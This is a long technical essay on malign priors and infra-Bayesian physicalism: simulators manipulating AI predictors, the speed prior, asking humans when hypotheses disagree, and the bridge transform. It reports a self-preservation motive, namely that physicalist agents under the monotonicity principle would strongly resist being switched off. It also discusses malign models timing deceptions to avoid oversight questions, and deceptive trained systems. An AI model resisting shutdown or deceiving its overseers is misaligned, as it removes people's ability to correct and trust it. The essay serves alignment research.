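*Some problems with making induction benign* describes such a method. People give a predictor the data they have and ask for the next bits, which will record what a person in a sealed room concludes after a year of thinking. Suppose the predictor, unlike the Solomonoff prior, already takes into account that it is a predictor in a physical world. Aliens can no longer gain from knowing something that the prior leaves out. But they can still guess what data the people will supply, build many predictors, and give each one that data followed by a manipulative message, so that the manipulated cases outnumber the real one.

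Even if the predictor could dismiss simulations as unreal, the aliens could build physical reconstructions of Earth with hidden nanobots, like those in Dai's example. They could fill some of their galaxies with these "zoo" Earths. Most physical Earths would then be zoos, and a predictor that gives every physical Earth equal weight would expect the aliens' message.

The predictor could weight planets by importance, as Matolcsi later recommended people do, which would favor natural Earths. But its designers would have to define importance before the predictor had learned anything about the universe. If the definition were slightly wrong, the aliens could give their zoos access to a region that scores highly but doesn't matter. Christiano was also pessimistic about this approach.

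The speed prior seems better suited to the problem because it penalizes running time, and a model of one person in one room is much smaller than a model of galaxies full of zoos. However, it misses programs that reason about the galaxies without simulating them. Such a program can be both short and fast. It can contain the laws of physics and a general method of reasoning, and use them to estimate how likely it is that Earth is a zoo, much as astronomers estimate the number of planets without simulating every star.

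A commenter objected that the program would still need to simulate the aliens to know what message they send. This is a good objection if the message is thousands of bits long, since abstract reasoning could hardly predict it exactly. It is weaker if the aliens want to change one yes-or-no answer, because a rough idea of their goals may be enough to predict the answer they want.

Programs that reason have a more general advantage under the speed prior. Suppose the laws of physics take 16,000 bits to write out, while a fast approximation that predicts the camera well takes 10 million. A program that contains the laws and a 50,000-bit reasoner can derive the approximation and then use it. This program is nearly 10 million bits shorter than one with the approximation written in, and is penalized only for the extra time it spends reasoning. The reasoner might just do harmless science, but it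 might also have goals of its own.

*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviews a similar dispute about trained AI systems. A deceptive system has to work out what its trainers want as well as pursue its own goal, and a strong penalty on computation might eliminate that extra work. The rebuttal is that when tasks are varied enough, selecting for either speed or simplicity favors systems that search for their own methods. A fast search tends to find whatever is easiest to find, which is often a simple method that runs slowly. The system's own search then favors simplicity, even though its designers selected for speed.

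### Asking a person when hypotheses disagree

Another approach is to leave the simulator hypotheses in the prior and try to catch their deceptive predictions. If the agent also keeps the true hypothesis under consideration, it will disagree with any deceptive prediction, and the agent can then ask a person.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proved that a version of this works for an agent that imitates a human demonstrator. The agent keeps a weighted set of models of the demonstrator. At each step it selects the leading models and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them gives it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the agent asks the demonstrator to act instead.

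In their toy example, the demonstrator chooses restaurant features for three fussy clients of a travel agency, and the agent considers about half a million models of these choices. At one point the leading models give one combination of features probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44. The agent uses the lowest of these, 0.11, although the true probability is 0.22. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the agent asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client left.

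Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true model, and $\alpha$ a threshold that determines how many models count as leading. The true model always stays in the leading set with a probability of at least $1-\alpha/w$. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbf{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3 \;\le\; |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

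The sum is finite, so questions must become rare. But $\alpha$ has to be smaller than $w$, so the bound grows with at least the fourth power of $1/w$. With two actions, $w = 1/1000$ and $\alpha = 1/100{,}000$, the true model stays in the set with 99 percent probability, but the bound is about $5\times10^{19}$. Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness and don't know whether it can be improved. They also assume that one of the agent's models is exactly right, which they consider unrealistic in many settings.

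Cohen presented the result in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, where Christiano described a case that no method of asking could handle with few questions. There are $N$ models, only one of them true, and $N$ decisions. At one unknown decision, all the false models output the same catastrophic action. At each of the others, a single false model outputs a wrong action and the rest output the correct one. The agent can't distinguish the dangerous decision from the others, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions grows as $1/w$, and Christiano thought that $w$ for a realistic model of a person was probably below $2^{-10^{14}}$.

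Cohen considered this case very unlikely. Most false models would mispredict the first ordinary paragraph, so early observations would eliminate many at once. The remaining models could all predict correctly, and the number of questions would depend on the weight of the malign models relative to the true one.

Kosoy replied with a short algorithm that makes this dependence explicit. For simplicity, it assumes that the models are deterministic and that there are only two actions, 0 and 1. It also assumes that the true model has prior weight at least $\delta$ and that all the malign models together have at most $\varepsilon$. The agent discards every model with weight below $\delta$, then adds up the weight of the surviving models that recommend each action. If one total exceeds the other by more than $\varepsilon$, or all the surviving models agree, the agent takes the favored action, and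 otherwise it asks.

While the total weight is much larger than $\varepsilon$, the agent asks only when the models are almost evenly split, so each answer eliminates about half of the weight. This takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ questions. After that, each answer eliminates at least one model, and since every model has a weight of at least $\delta$, there can be only about $\varepsilon/\delta$ left. The number of questions is therefore of order

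$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is $2^{-20}$ and $\delta$ is $2^{-30}$, that is roughly a thousand questions. Christiano agreed that this settled the deterministic case, and expected the count to grow with the square of $\varepsilon/\delta$ when people act partly at random. But he thought there was a significant probability that $\varepsilon/\delta$ was $2^{100}$ or more. At one question per second, $2^{100}$ questions would take about three trillion times the age of the universe.

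Whether the ratio is that large depends on how many bits a malign model saves over an honest one. Christiano pointed out that if the models take a trillion bits each, a difference of 100 bits is only one part in ten billion, and it would be surprising if their lengths were so close. Cohen's best guess was that malign models are longer, because they have to compute the truth and also decide when to lie, so removing the second task should leave a shorter program. Christiano answered that the part that computes the truth can be longer than the whole program, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it.

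*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes an argument close to Cohen's about a proposed AI that only explains and predicts. If a theory needed ten extra bits of instructions for a hidden agenda, its prior weight would be divided by 1,024, and the agenda would probably also make its predictions worse. Neither penalty clearly applies to simulators, who need no extra instructions and predict accurately until they deceive. The proposed AI might still be safer because each variable in its theories has only a few direct causes, and a program that generates a whole civilization may have no short description in that form.

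Cohen also noted that the ratio is only an upper limit. If many malign models deceive at the same moment, one answer eliminates them all, and no single model gains by choosing a less useful moment just to waste the questioner's time. Christiano replied that a competent model would not deceive when it expected a question. Neither proved how such models would time their deceptions.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) develops the idea of asking for help further. It scores an agent by its chance of getting through every step without a catastrophe, and requires the agent to do nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often. This makes the goal precise but doesn't show that the ratio for simulators is small.

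### A random automaton for the bridge rule

Kosoy at first saw little reason to worry about a huge ratio, because it would mean that people almost certainly live in a simulation. Kosoy later retracted this because simulators can save bits on the bridge rule. The next proposal was to change the prior to reduce the ratio.

The new prior uses a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. The automaton reads one symbol at a time, and a table gives the next state for every combination of state and symbol. Here it also produces output as it reads. To draw a hypothesis from this prior:

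1. Draw a program from the Solomonoff prior.
2. Draw a number $m$ with a probability proportional to $m^{-1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ (unrelated to Cohen's threshold) is close to zero.
3. Draw an automaton with $m$ states, filling in its table at random.
4. Run the program's output through the automaton. The result is the hypothesis's prediction of the agent's observations.

The program is supposed to supply the physics, and the automaton is supposed to supply the bridge rule. The physics should have a short description but may take a long time to compute, while the bridge rule may have a long description but should be easy to compute. A small $\alpha$ makes large automata common. If $\alpha$ is 0.01, for example, the automaton has more than a million states about 87 percent of the time. Kosoy's idea was that simulators should gain nothing by shortening their bridge rules, since every hypothesis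 is already allowed a long one.

The result is still a universal prior, and it differs from the Solomonoff prior by at most a constant factor. Kosoy acknowledged this, but pointed out that the simulators' advantage is also only a constant factor. General theorems about universal priors hold whatever these constants are, so they can't show whether the repair works.

Christiano had considered a similar idea and found a problem. The physics could be a giant world that runs every possible computation, like Schmidhuber's program, and the automaton could use its unpenalized complexity to select whichever computation gives the right answers. Hypotheses would then no longer be penalized for the length of their laws.

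Kosoy replied that a random automaton is very unlikely to make the right selection. Selecting a program of $n$ bits takes a particular automaton with about $n$ states. If the symbols are 0 and 1, those states have $2n$ entries in the table, and each entry is correct with probability $1/m$. There are $m!/(m-n)!$ ways to choose which of the $m$ states play the $n$ roles, so the probability that the random automaton contains the required one is about

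$$\frac{m!}{(m-n)!}\,m^{-2n}\approx m^{-n}$$

This is far below $2^{-n}$, the weight of the same program in the Solomonoff prior. If $n$ is 10 and $m$ is 1,000, the selection takes about 100 bits, while including the program in the physics takes 10 bits.

By the same arithmetic, the true bridge rule takes many bits to specify. Suppose translating physics into pixels takes one particular automaton with 50 states. A random automaton with 1,000 states contains it with a probability of about $1000^{-50}$, which corresponds to about 500 bits. Simulators who write the signal in plain form might need only two states, or about 20 bits. They could also rely on small automata, since with $\alpha$ at 0.01 about one draw in a hundred has a single state, which corresponds to under seven bits. If the bridge rule needs one specific machine, the proposal only moves the bits that specify it from the program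 to the automaton, and the simulators keep their advantage.

The repair could still work if a great many automata turn the true physics into the right readings, because their weights add up. Kosoy expected to be able to prove that two agents in the same universe, with roughly the same information, reach similar beliefs as $\alpha$ approaches zero, which would prevent the disagreement between the AI and the farmer. A proof would have to compare the combined weight of the automata that work with the true laws to the combined weight of those that work with the simulators' worlds, and show that the ratio is manageable. It would also have to show that the agent still learns at a reasonable speed, since a large random automaton can turn an orderly world into apparent noise.

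A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign* made a related suggestion, that a hypothesis could use the agent's own source code while adding almost no bits to its length. An instruction to find where this code is running would then be short, which would directly shorten the index. The commenter also considered supplying models of physics or bridge rules in the same way, though the designers would have to know them in advance.

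### Reasoning as well as the simulators

Christiano was wary of any attempt to write down the right prior. He expected several flaws, including the bridge rule, the choice of programming language, and the failure to account for being a predictor whose decisions matter. An attacker could exploit whichever flaw the designers missed. Kosoy thought most flaws would be harmless. A prior biased toward some kind of world gives extra weight to simulators who evolved in such worlds, but those simulators probably share the bias and will look for targets in similar worlds. If our world isn't one of them, they are less likely to simulate it, so much of their extra weight is wasted.

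Christiano preferred to make the agent reason as well as any simulator in its prior, which he called being epistemically competitive. If the agent notices, as the simulators do, that some decisions matter far more than others, it can give more weight to the possibility that it is making an important decision. The simulators then no longer have a better prior than the agent, and the designers wouldn't need to list the flaws in advance. Christiano added that an AI that reasons less well than its rivals would be in trouble for other reasons.

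This requires an algorithm that nobody has written. Kosoy found it somewhat encouraging that a simulator hypothesis is an efficient program that models both the simulators' world and ours, which suggests that an efficient program can account for both possibilities. Christiano replied that the simulators have an easier task because they only have to think about a short list of worlds, while the agent has to search widely enough to find the true one.

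The automaton prior remains a sketch. None of the post titles listed in *Malign Prior Arguments* (last updated in February 2026) mentions it, and Kosoy's published work turned to infra-Bayesian physicalism.

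## 2021 to 2026: agents that search the world for their own program

The automaton prior changed the penalty for a bridge rule but still required every hypothesis to contain one. At the end of November 2021, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed eliminating bridge rules in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Their aims included protecting agents from simulators and correcting a fault that Cartesian agents would have even if nobody were simulating them.

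Suppose someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, and every pixel goes black for the first time. On one hypothesis, physics carries on as usual. On a rival hypothesis, physics is ordinary while any pixel is lit, but the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, doubles as soon as all of them are black. A physicist would dismiss the rival, because a towel can't change a constant of nature. A Cartesian agent's hypotheses already translate physics into pixels, so the rival only has to add a condition on the pixels and a change to the laws:

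$$\text{Extra bits (Cartesian)} = L(\text{all pixels black}) + L(\text{change})$$

A hypothesis about particles has no pixels to refer to. It first has to describe what a camera is and which camera it means:

$$\text{Extra bits (no viewpoint)} = L(\text{bridge rule}) + L(\text{index}) + L(\text{all pixels black}) + L(\text{change})$$

If the condition and the change take 10 bits each, the Cartesian agent gives the rival odds of about one in a million. The second sum adds the 20,000 bits assumed earlier for the bridge rule and Hutter's 111 bits for the index, for a total of 20,131 bits, so the rival gets practically no weight.

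Black pixels could also trigger any other change in the laws, and the agent has to add up the probabilities of all these hypotheses. If the weights of the possible changes sum to nearly one, the agent assigns a probability of about one in a thousand to the laws of physics changing in some way when its camera goes dark. Earlier data can't rule these hypotheses out, because they all agree with ordinary physics until the first black picture. An agent that acted on these odds might put great effort into keeping its lens uncovered. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a follow-up for which Kosoy supplied the mathematics, calls this the problem of privilege and describes it as the main reason for developing the framework.

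Cartesian agents also have trouble with theories about their own origins. People count evolution's explanation of why they exist as evidence for the theory, and they use the theory to predict that bacteria will become resistant to antibiotics. A Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted, so it doesn't count explaining that existence as evidence for a theory.

Kosoy and Appel expected the reply that a Solomonoff learner needs only a fixed number of mistakes, perhaps a kilobyte's worth, to learn a bridge rule. They answered that practical algorithms can make far more. An agent that has to guess an $n$-bit password, and learns only whether each guess is right, needs on the order of $2^n$ guesses, so 20 extra bits multiply its learning time by about a million.

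### A search in place of a bridge rule

In Kosoy and Appel's framework, a hypothesis describes a world without mentioning anyone's sensors. The agent knows its own source code, which takes the history of its observations and actions and returns its next action. To find out what a hypothesis predicts, the agent searches the described world for anything that runs this code. If something there runs it on a history that ends in a red room, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The hypothesis needs no bits for a bridge rule, because the agent derives the rule from the world and its own code. The hypothesis also needs no index, because the search covers the whole world.

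The agent then needs a definition of what it means for a world to run a program. Kosoy explained the definition to Filan with the red room. On seeing the room, the program might decide to lift its left arm or its right arm. If the world would look different depending on which it chose, the world is running the program on that input. Otherwise, nothing shows that the program is running. The molecules in Finney's vat of water would collide in the same way whatever a person's brain computed, so by this test the vat isn't running the brain.

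The test doesn't count copies. Kosoy asked Filan to consider one AI running on two servers in different rooms, then on two servers side by side, then on a single machine that computes every byte twice to catch errors. There is no clear point at which two copies become one. In UDASSA, a thicker computer could give a simulated person more weight, but here the world either runs the program on a given history or doesn't, perhaps with some probability. A world can still run the program on two different histories, one with a red room and one with a green room.

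If a world doesn't run the agent's code, the agent can mostly ignore it, since its choices make no difference there. If two hypotheses are equally simple, but one gives the agent a 50 percent chance of existing and the other a 0.1 percent chance, the first will have about 500 times as much influence on what the agent does. This is how a theory like evolution gains influence by explaining the agent's existence. A hypothesis on which every possible history happens somewhere usually has little influence too, because everything happens whatever the agent decides. Hutter instead excluded such theories by counting the length of the index against them.

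### Sets of probabilities and lists of answers

An agent that is part of its world can't hold a complete description of it, so Kosoy and Appel built on their earlier theory of infra-Bayesianism, which doesn't require one. Instead of the single probability distribution an ordinary Bayesian has, an infra-Bayesian agent has a set of distributions and judges every plan by its worst expected loss over the set. If a bet loses \$10 on heads and the agent has no idea how biased the coin is, the set contains a distribution for every possible bias, and the worst expected loss is \$10. Someone who assumed the coin was fair would expect to lose \$5. Economists call this ignorance of the probabilities themselves Knightian uncertainty.

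As long as the true distribution is in the set, the agent's expected loss will be no higher than the worst case it calculated. Kosoy's example is a sequence in which the bits on even days follow a pattern and the bits on odd days follow no rule the agent can think of. A Bayesian agent that assumes the odd bits are fair coin tosses may be wrong about them, and the error can also prevent it from learning the pattern in the even bits. An infra-Bayesian agent doesn't have to assume anything about the odd bits.

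Each member of the set, which Kosoy and Appel call a contribution, may also have probabilities that add up to less than one. The missing probability adds nothing to the loss. If a contribution is in the set, so is every smaller one.

A hypothesis about the world uses two collections:

- $\Gamma$ contains lists of answers. Each list $y$ gives an output for every program the agent might care about. At most one list is correct, and the agent doesn't know which. Programs that never stop get invented outputs, which is harmless because no observation could contradict them.
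- $\Phi$ contains the possible histories $x$ of the physical world. Each hypothesis can describe them in its own terms, such as particles, fields or cells on a grid.

The hypothesis, written $\Theta$, is a set of contributions over pairs $(y,x)$. It describes what the physical world would be like if the programs had these outputs. The agent still gives simple hypotheses more weight than complicated ones, and uses the worst case only within each hypothesis.

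The last ingredient is the set $\alpha$ of all answer lists consistent with what has physically happened. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses 7 × 9 as an example. If every list in $\alpha$ gives 63, the world has computed 7 × 9. If one list gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing in the world depends on the answer, so nobody has entered 7 × 9 in a working calculator or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

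### The bridge transform

The bridge transform takes a hypothesis about answers and physics and works out which sets $\alpha$ are possible. Its result, $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$, contains every contribution $\theta$ over triples $(y,\alpha,x)$ that meets two conditions. First, $y$ must belong to $\alpha$ wherever $\theta$ is above zero, since the correct answers can't conflict with what has happened. Second, for every function $s$ that replaces answer lists with other answer lists, the contribution

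$$\theta_s(y',x)=\sum_{\substack{(y,\alpha)\,:\,s(y)=y',\\ y'\in\alpha}}\theta(y,\alpha,x)$$

must belong to $\Theta$. To calculate $\theta_s$, replace each list $y$ with $s(y)$, delete the cases in which the new list isn't in $\alpha$, and then forget $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ really contains all the answers that fit the physical facts, exchanging one of them for another has to produce something the hypothesis already allows.

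In the red room, the agent's program can output left or right, and the physical history records which arm the robot raises. Here are three hypotheses about the robot.

| Hypothesis | Left arm rises if the answer is left | Left arm rises if the answer is right | Is the world running the program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program controls the robot | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| A timer controls the robot | 100% | 100% | Not necessarily |
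| Sometimes one, sometimes the other | 80% | 30% | With a probability of at least 50% |

Under the first hypothesis, if the answer is left and the left arm rises, $\alpha$ cannot contain both answers. Changing the answer to right would give a world in which the answer is right but the left arm rises, which the hypothesis rules out. So $\alpha$ must contain only left, and the world must be running the program. Under the second hypothesis, the same change gives a permitted world, so $\alpha$ may contain both answers and the program may not be running.

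Under the third hypothesis, the left arm rises at least 30 percent of the time whatever the program's answer is, and the right arm at least 20 percent. That combined 50 percent could occur without the program running. The remaining 50 percent depends on the program's answer, so the program must be running with at least 50 percent probability. Kosoy and Appel prove that this holds for any program with two possible answers.

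If a program has three possible answers, 0, 1 and 2, a world can run it partly. Suppose a lamp can be off whatever the program's answer is, but can be on only if the answer is 0 or 1. When the lamp is on, the largest possible $\alpha$ is $\{0, 1\}$, so the physical world encodes that the answer isn't 2, but not whether it is 0 or 1.

### Why a single distribution fails

A reader asked whether the theory could use ordinary probabilities. Kosoy replied that it couldn't, because more or less every program would then count as running. In the example of the robot on a timer, the hypothesis might give each of the two answers a probability of exactly one half. The arm moves the same way whichever answer is correct, so $\alpha$ should be able to contain both. But one permitted exchange turns both answers into left. Left then has a probability of one, but the hypothesis allows it only one half, so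 the test fails. The test succeeds if the hypothesis instead contains every possible distribution over the two answers, because one of those distributions gives left a probability of one.

Ordinary probabilities also lead the agent to choose badly. To evaluate an action, the agent counts only the part of the expected loss that comes from cases in which its program takes that action. Suppose a single distribution gives action A a probability of 99 percent and a loss of 10, and action B a probability of 1 percent and a loss of 100. The agent then calculates a loss of 9.9 for A and 1 for B, so it chooses B, the worse action, because it thought B unlikely. Leaving its own behavior completely open avoids this, since the set then includes, for each action, a distribution that gives that action a probability of one.

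The agent takes responsibility only for histories that it could have lived through. The world must also run the agent's code on every earlier stage of the history, and each earlier action must be one the code would have returned. Without this rule, the agent could never trust its memory, because someone might have started a copy of it with false memories. Simulators therefore can't use a copy that begins mid-life with an invented past.

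As a check, Kosoy and Appel translated ordinary Cartesian environments into the new framework. They proved that each policy keeps the same expected loss, provided that nothing in the environment simulates the agent in situations it never reaches.

### An agent that can't object to a program

A physicalist agent's preferences can't refer directly to physical things. If it valued paperclips, a hypothesis about quantum fields would need another bridge rule to find the paperclips. Simulators could exploit that rule, and a hypothesis in which physics changes when all the paperclips are red would again need only a few extra bits. Kosoy and Appel therefore defined losses over which programs the world runs and what they output. Their paperclip maximizer tries to make the world run computations of a physics that contains many paperclips. Such an agent can't distinguish a thing from a simulation of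 it, as Kosoy accepted when Filan pressed the point.

This way of defining losses led to the part of the theory that Kosoy considered most controversial. The original bridge transform never rules out that a program is running. For the robot on a timer, $\alpha$ may contain both answers, but it may also contain only one. Kosoy and Appel wanted this because a more detailed description of the world might reveal computations that a coarser one had missed. For example, quantum fields might consist of something smaller that is running other programs.

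Because the agent judges each action by its worst case and can't rule out programs running unseen, some preferences can't affect what it does. Suppose it assigns a loss of 10 to a world that runs a program simulating someone in agony, and preventing the simulation adds a loss of 1. Even if the agent acts, the program might still be running somewhere unseen, so the worst case is 11 if it acts and 10 if it doesn't, and it never acts. The resulting restriction is that running more programs can never increase the agent's loss, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle.

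For a selfish agent that can experience only a red room or a green room, the loss must be greatest if the world runs it in neither room and smallest if the world runs it in both. In Kosoy and Appel's version of selfishness, the best-off copy determines the loss. If the red room has a loss of 2 and the green room a loss of 7, an agent in both rooms has a loss of 2. Death is always the worst outcome, and an extra copy never makes things worse, however miserable that copy is. Such an agent would not drop an anvil on its head, because it understands that the world would then stop running its code. But it would also have a strong reason to resist being switched off.

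People clearly don't think this way, because they can imagine lives and worlds worse than nothing. Kosoy and Appel suggested several explanations. Humans might not be perfect physicalists, or the theory might be wrong. Someone who seems to prefer death might be giving some probability to an afterlife. Or perhaps people should accept the principle. One reader defended it on evolutionary grounds, arguing that intense suffering warned our ancestors of threats to their survival, and that a preference for death is a side effect of making the warning so strong. This might explain how the preference arose, but it doesn't show that it's mistaken. In a review a year later, Kosoy still called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the framework.

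Kosoy and Appel thought an AI that applied the principle to its user's preferences would usually act well. It would choose badly if it had to pick between the destruction of everything and something worse, but it would face that choice only after a great deal else had gone wrong. A more worrying case is an AI that has to compromise between several users. It might create a separate world for each user and ignore atrocities against Bob in the world it had made for Alice.

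### The conservative bridge transform

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the original version the liberal bridge transform and replaces it with a conservative one, which starts from $\mathrm{Br}(\Theta)$ and keeps only the contributions whose sets $\alpha$ are as large as possible. A larger $\alpha$ means the physical world settles fewer answers, so these are the cases where the fewest programs are running. The conservative transform then adds whatever the exchange condition requires, along with mixtures and smaller contributions, so that the result is again a proper set.

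For the robot on a timer, the liberal transform allows three sets: left alone, right alone, and both. The conservative transform keeps only the last, and the agent concludes that the program isn't running. In general, the agent assumes that a program isn't running unless the hypothesis gives a reason it must be. The agent in the earlier example can now expect its payment to prevent the simulated agony, and the monotonicity principle no longer applies. Selfish agents can also care about all their copies, not only the best-off one.

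Kosoy and Appel had considered nearly the same change in 2021 and called it an easy way out. They expected it to interfere with learning, because more information could then overturn a confident conclusion. The 2025 post gives an example in which a program has two possible answers, 1 and 2, and only one physical history is possible. An agent that knows nothing about the answer concludes that the program isn't running. If it then learns that the answer is 1, it concludes that the program is running, which it had just ruled out. Under the liberal transform, extra information can only narrow the possibilities.

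The newer version therefore allows more natural preferences but loses a useful mathematical property. Kosoy thinks the old principle still expresses something true about learning, since an agent can discover that a program is running but can never confidently discover that one isn't. An agent that wants to prevent a program from running may have to rely on an assumption that no evidence can confirm.

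The change also affects the framework's account of quantum mechanics. As Kosoy described it to Filan, the universe gives a value to every quantity that someone could measure. Each value separately follows the Born rule, but the hypothesis does not specify the correlations between them. In the worst case, the correlations are those that require the fewest programs to run. In ordinary experiments this gives a single world, so an observer needs no index to specify a branch. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* develops the idea but describes the framework as "still somewhat tentative". Several of its proofs use the monotonicity principle, and redoing them without it is left for future work.

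### What the simulators lose

Simulators lose most of their known advantages when an agent searches for its own program. Writing the camera's signal into electron spins saved Kosoy's illustrative 100 bits only because every hypothesis had to contain a readout. Dai's trillion simulations gained 40 bits only because each could have its own index, and the new framework doesn't count copies. If we remove the pointers from Dai's two sums, the laws still cancel, leaving only the starting conditions, which are simple in both universes.

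Kosoy and Appel conclude that simulators could still try to manipulate a physicalist agent, but that simulation hypotheses would not be overwhelmingly more likely than the true one. An agent that asks a person whenever its leading hypotheses disagree would then have a manageable number of questions to ask.

The conclusion is most convincing if the simulators' laws are about as long as ours. If their laws are much shorter, their hypothesis may still start with a higher probability, because the search will find the agent in their world without adding to the hypothesis's length for the choice of which worlds to simulate. But they might have to simulate an enormous number of worlds before they reached ours, and so run the agent on many different histories, which would reduce their influence on its decisions. Nobody has calculated how these effects balance.

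It's also unclear how many bits a physicalist hypothesis saves. It has to connect the outputs of programs to physical events, and Filan asked how much work it takes to specify this connection. Kosoy replied that the prior covers every possible connection and the agent uses evidence to narrow them down. But if a hypothesis had to specify separately that a particular piece of silicon runs a particular program, that would be a bridge rule, and it would take extra bits. The hypothesis saves those bits only if the connection follows from the physics, as it should when the laws alone determine what the silicon does. The 2021 post left the choice of a suitable simplicity prior as an open problem, so it gives no bit counts to compare with Hutter's or Xu's.

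In a later sketch of such a prior, Kosoy generates the world with a random program that can look up other programs' answers in two lists. The random program may declare that the physical facts distinguish the lists only if it has looked up an answer on which the lists differ. Roughly, a world would then run a program if the world's history depended on that program's answer. The connection would follow from how the world works, but the sketch so far only defines it, without a calculation.

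### Would two physicalists agree?

The economist Robert Aumann proved that two people who start with the same prior and know each other's current beliefs can't disagree. His theorem may not apply to Cartesian agents because each one's prior is about its own observations, so an AI could be certain it was in a simulation while the farmer standing next to it wasn't certain of this. Physicalist hypotheses describe the same worlds for everyone, and Kosoy conjectured to Filan, but had not proved, that a theorem like Aumann's would hold for physicalist agents in the same universe.

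One difficulty is that simulators might run the AI and not the farmer. The farmer's choices would then matter only in the real world, while the AI's would matter in the simulations too, so the two could have reason to act differently even if they gave every world the same weight. Without the bridge rule, the disagreement should at least be much milder than $2^{100}$ to 1. Another difficulty is that a theorem would guarantee only that the two agree, and they could agree on something false.

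They would also have to agree on which programs are running, which seems to depend on what each of them knows. If a hypothesis includes the fact that 7 × 9 is 63, the bridge transform treats that fact as physically present. Kosoy and Appel point out that this may be less subjective than it looks. An agent that knows the answer is part of the world, so the answer is physically present in its memory, and anyone who knows about the agent should accept this. They suggest building a formal theory around the idea, but the 2021 post doesn't contain one.

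### Knowing one's own code

The search works only if the agent knows what to look for. A programmer can meet this requirement fairly easily by writing a program that reconstructs its own text, a technique called quining. People don't know their own source code, but Kosoy argues that they could follow a procedure that has access to its own text, in effect running a physicalist agent inside their heads. Someone who only wants to judge how well another agent behaves as a physicalist needs to know that agent's code, but the agent doesn't need to know it.

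The longer an agent's code, the better the agent resists the towel hypothesis. A physicalist hypothesis can refer to the agent's program and the input on which every pixel is black, instead of describing the camera in terms of particles. According to Kosoy and Appel, this takes about as many bits as the program itself. An agent with a million-bit program is therefore very well protected, while one with a 50-bit program has little protection. They also cite a result that the length of an agent's code limits its intelligence, as measured under the Solomonoff prior, so a very capable agent shouldn't have a very short program.

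Damage to the code is harder to handle. Kosoy told Filan that one can treat a modified agent as a special case of a destroyed one, since the world no longer runs the original program. This gives an agent a reason to protect its processor that AIXItl lacked in Soares's cosmic ray example. But the 2025 post notes that formal guarantees still require assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory, so they don't cover an agent whose memory has already changed.

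### Could a Cartesian agent discover physicalism?

For a selfish agent, physicalism amounts to an unusual prior over its own observations. The Solomonoff prior includes every computable way of making predictions, but a Cartesian agent that uses it may not find the physicalist way by itself, because describing it requires the agent's source code. AIXI is uncomputable and has no finite code, so this hypothesis isn't available to it. A computable agent with a million bits of code would give the hypothesis a weight of about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. A camera that delivers four gigabits a second soon produces a million bits of data, but the data raise that weight only if physicalism predicts them better than the agent's existing hypotheses do.

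Kosoy has suggested two ways around this. An agent with access to a computer might find that the computer can run a short version of the agent's own program, and a hypothesis could then refer to that version with a short description. Or one of the agent's hypotheses might be a small physicalist reasoner that tries to predict as well as possible to keep its weight. This reasoner must be simpler than the agent that contains it, so it would work less well. Kosoy speculated that people may reason about physics in this way, which might help explain why they took so long to give up the idea that the Earth is at the center of the universe.

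The second route could defeat one malign hypothesis by introducing another. The internal reasoner has its own goal, and Kosoy thought that two such reasoners inside different agents could have different goals. Kosoy said this might be "out of the frying pan and into the fire". The problem resembles the earlier one with the speed prior, which could favor short programs that reason well but have their own aims.

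An AI could also measure description lengths relative to its own source code, so that mentioning the code would add no length to a hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel note that this might make the Cartesian and physicalist views roughly equivalent for selfish agents, so that existing algorithms could reason as physicalists. But if every hypothesis could mention the agent without becoming longer, the hypothesis that physics changes when the agent's camera goes dark would presumably have a short description again.

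Humans may be Cartesian agents, since they find the monotonicity principle so unnatural. For this case Kosoy proposed an AI that treats its user as special but not itself. Each hypothesis must then include a bridge rule that locates the user's observations in the physical world, which again adds to the hypothesis's complexity. Such an AI could believe a simulation hypothesis that a physicalist would find unlikely. Kosoy doesn't consider this a failure of alignment, because the user would find the same hypothesis just as convincing. Simulators could then exploit the mistake in both the AI and its user.

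### Learning without fatal experiments

Kosoy and Appel proved that the bridge transform has many of the mathematical properties they wanted, but not that a physicalist agent learns quickly. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the missing theory of learning the biggest hole in the framework. In 2022 Kosoy expected to be able to prove the simple result that if an agent can find out which world it is in through a harmless experiment, it should do about as well as if it had known from the start. This result depends heavily on the experiment being harmless, since an agent can't learn about the danger of anvils by dropping one on itself.

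Kosoy has since renamed the framework formal computational realism and proposed a different definition of learning. The agent first trains with no contact with the outside world, so it can make mistakes without entering a trap. During this phase it runs computations on a simulator and learns from the results. It learns about mathematics, such as what its beliefs about physics imply for different plans, while its prior about the physical world stays fixed. It then writes a program for a controller, which deals with the world from then on.

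This works only if the agent ignores the side effects of its own computations, including any harm to people it simulates in detail. Kosoy acknowledged that these effects might matter for safety, but thought that a process with no access to outside observations would be unlikely to learn how to attack the systems around it. The definition also takes the prior over physical worlds as given. If that prior gives simulators too much weight, better mathematics will only help the agent predict more accurately what the simulators want it to do.

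## 2022 to 2026: how reinforcement learning agents model their position and their reward

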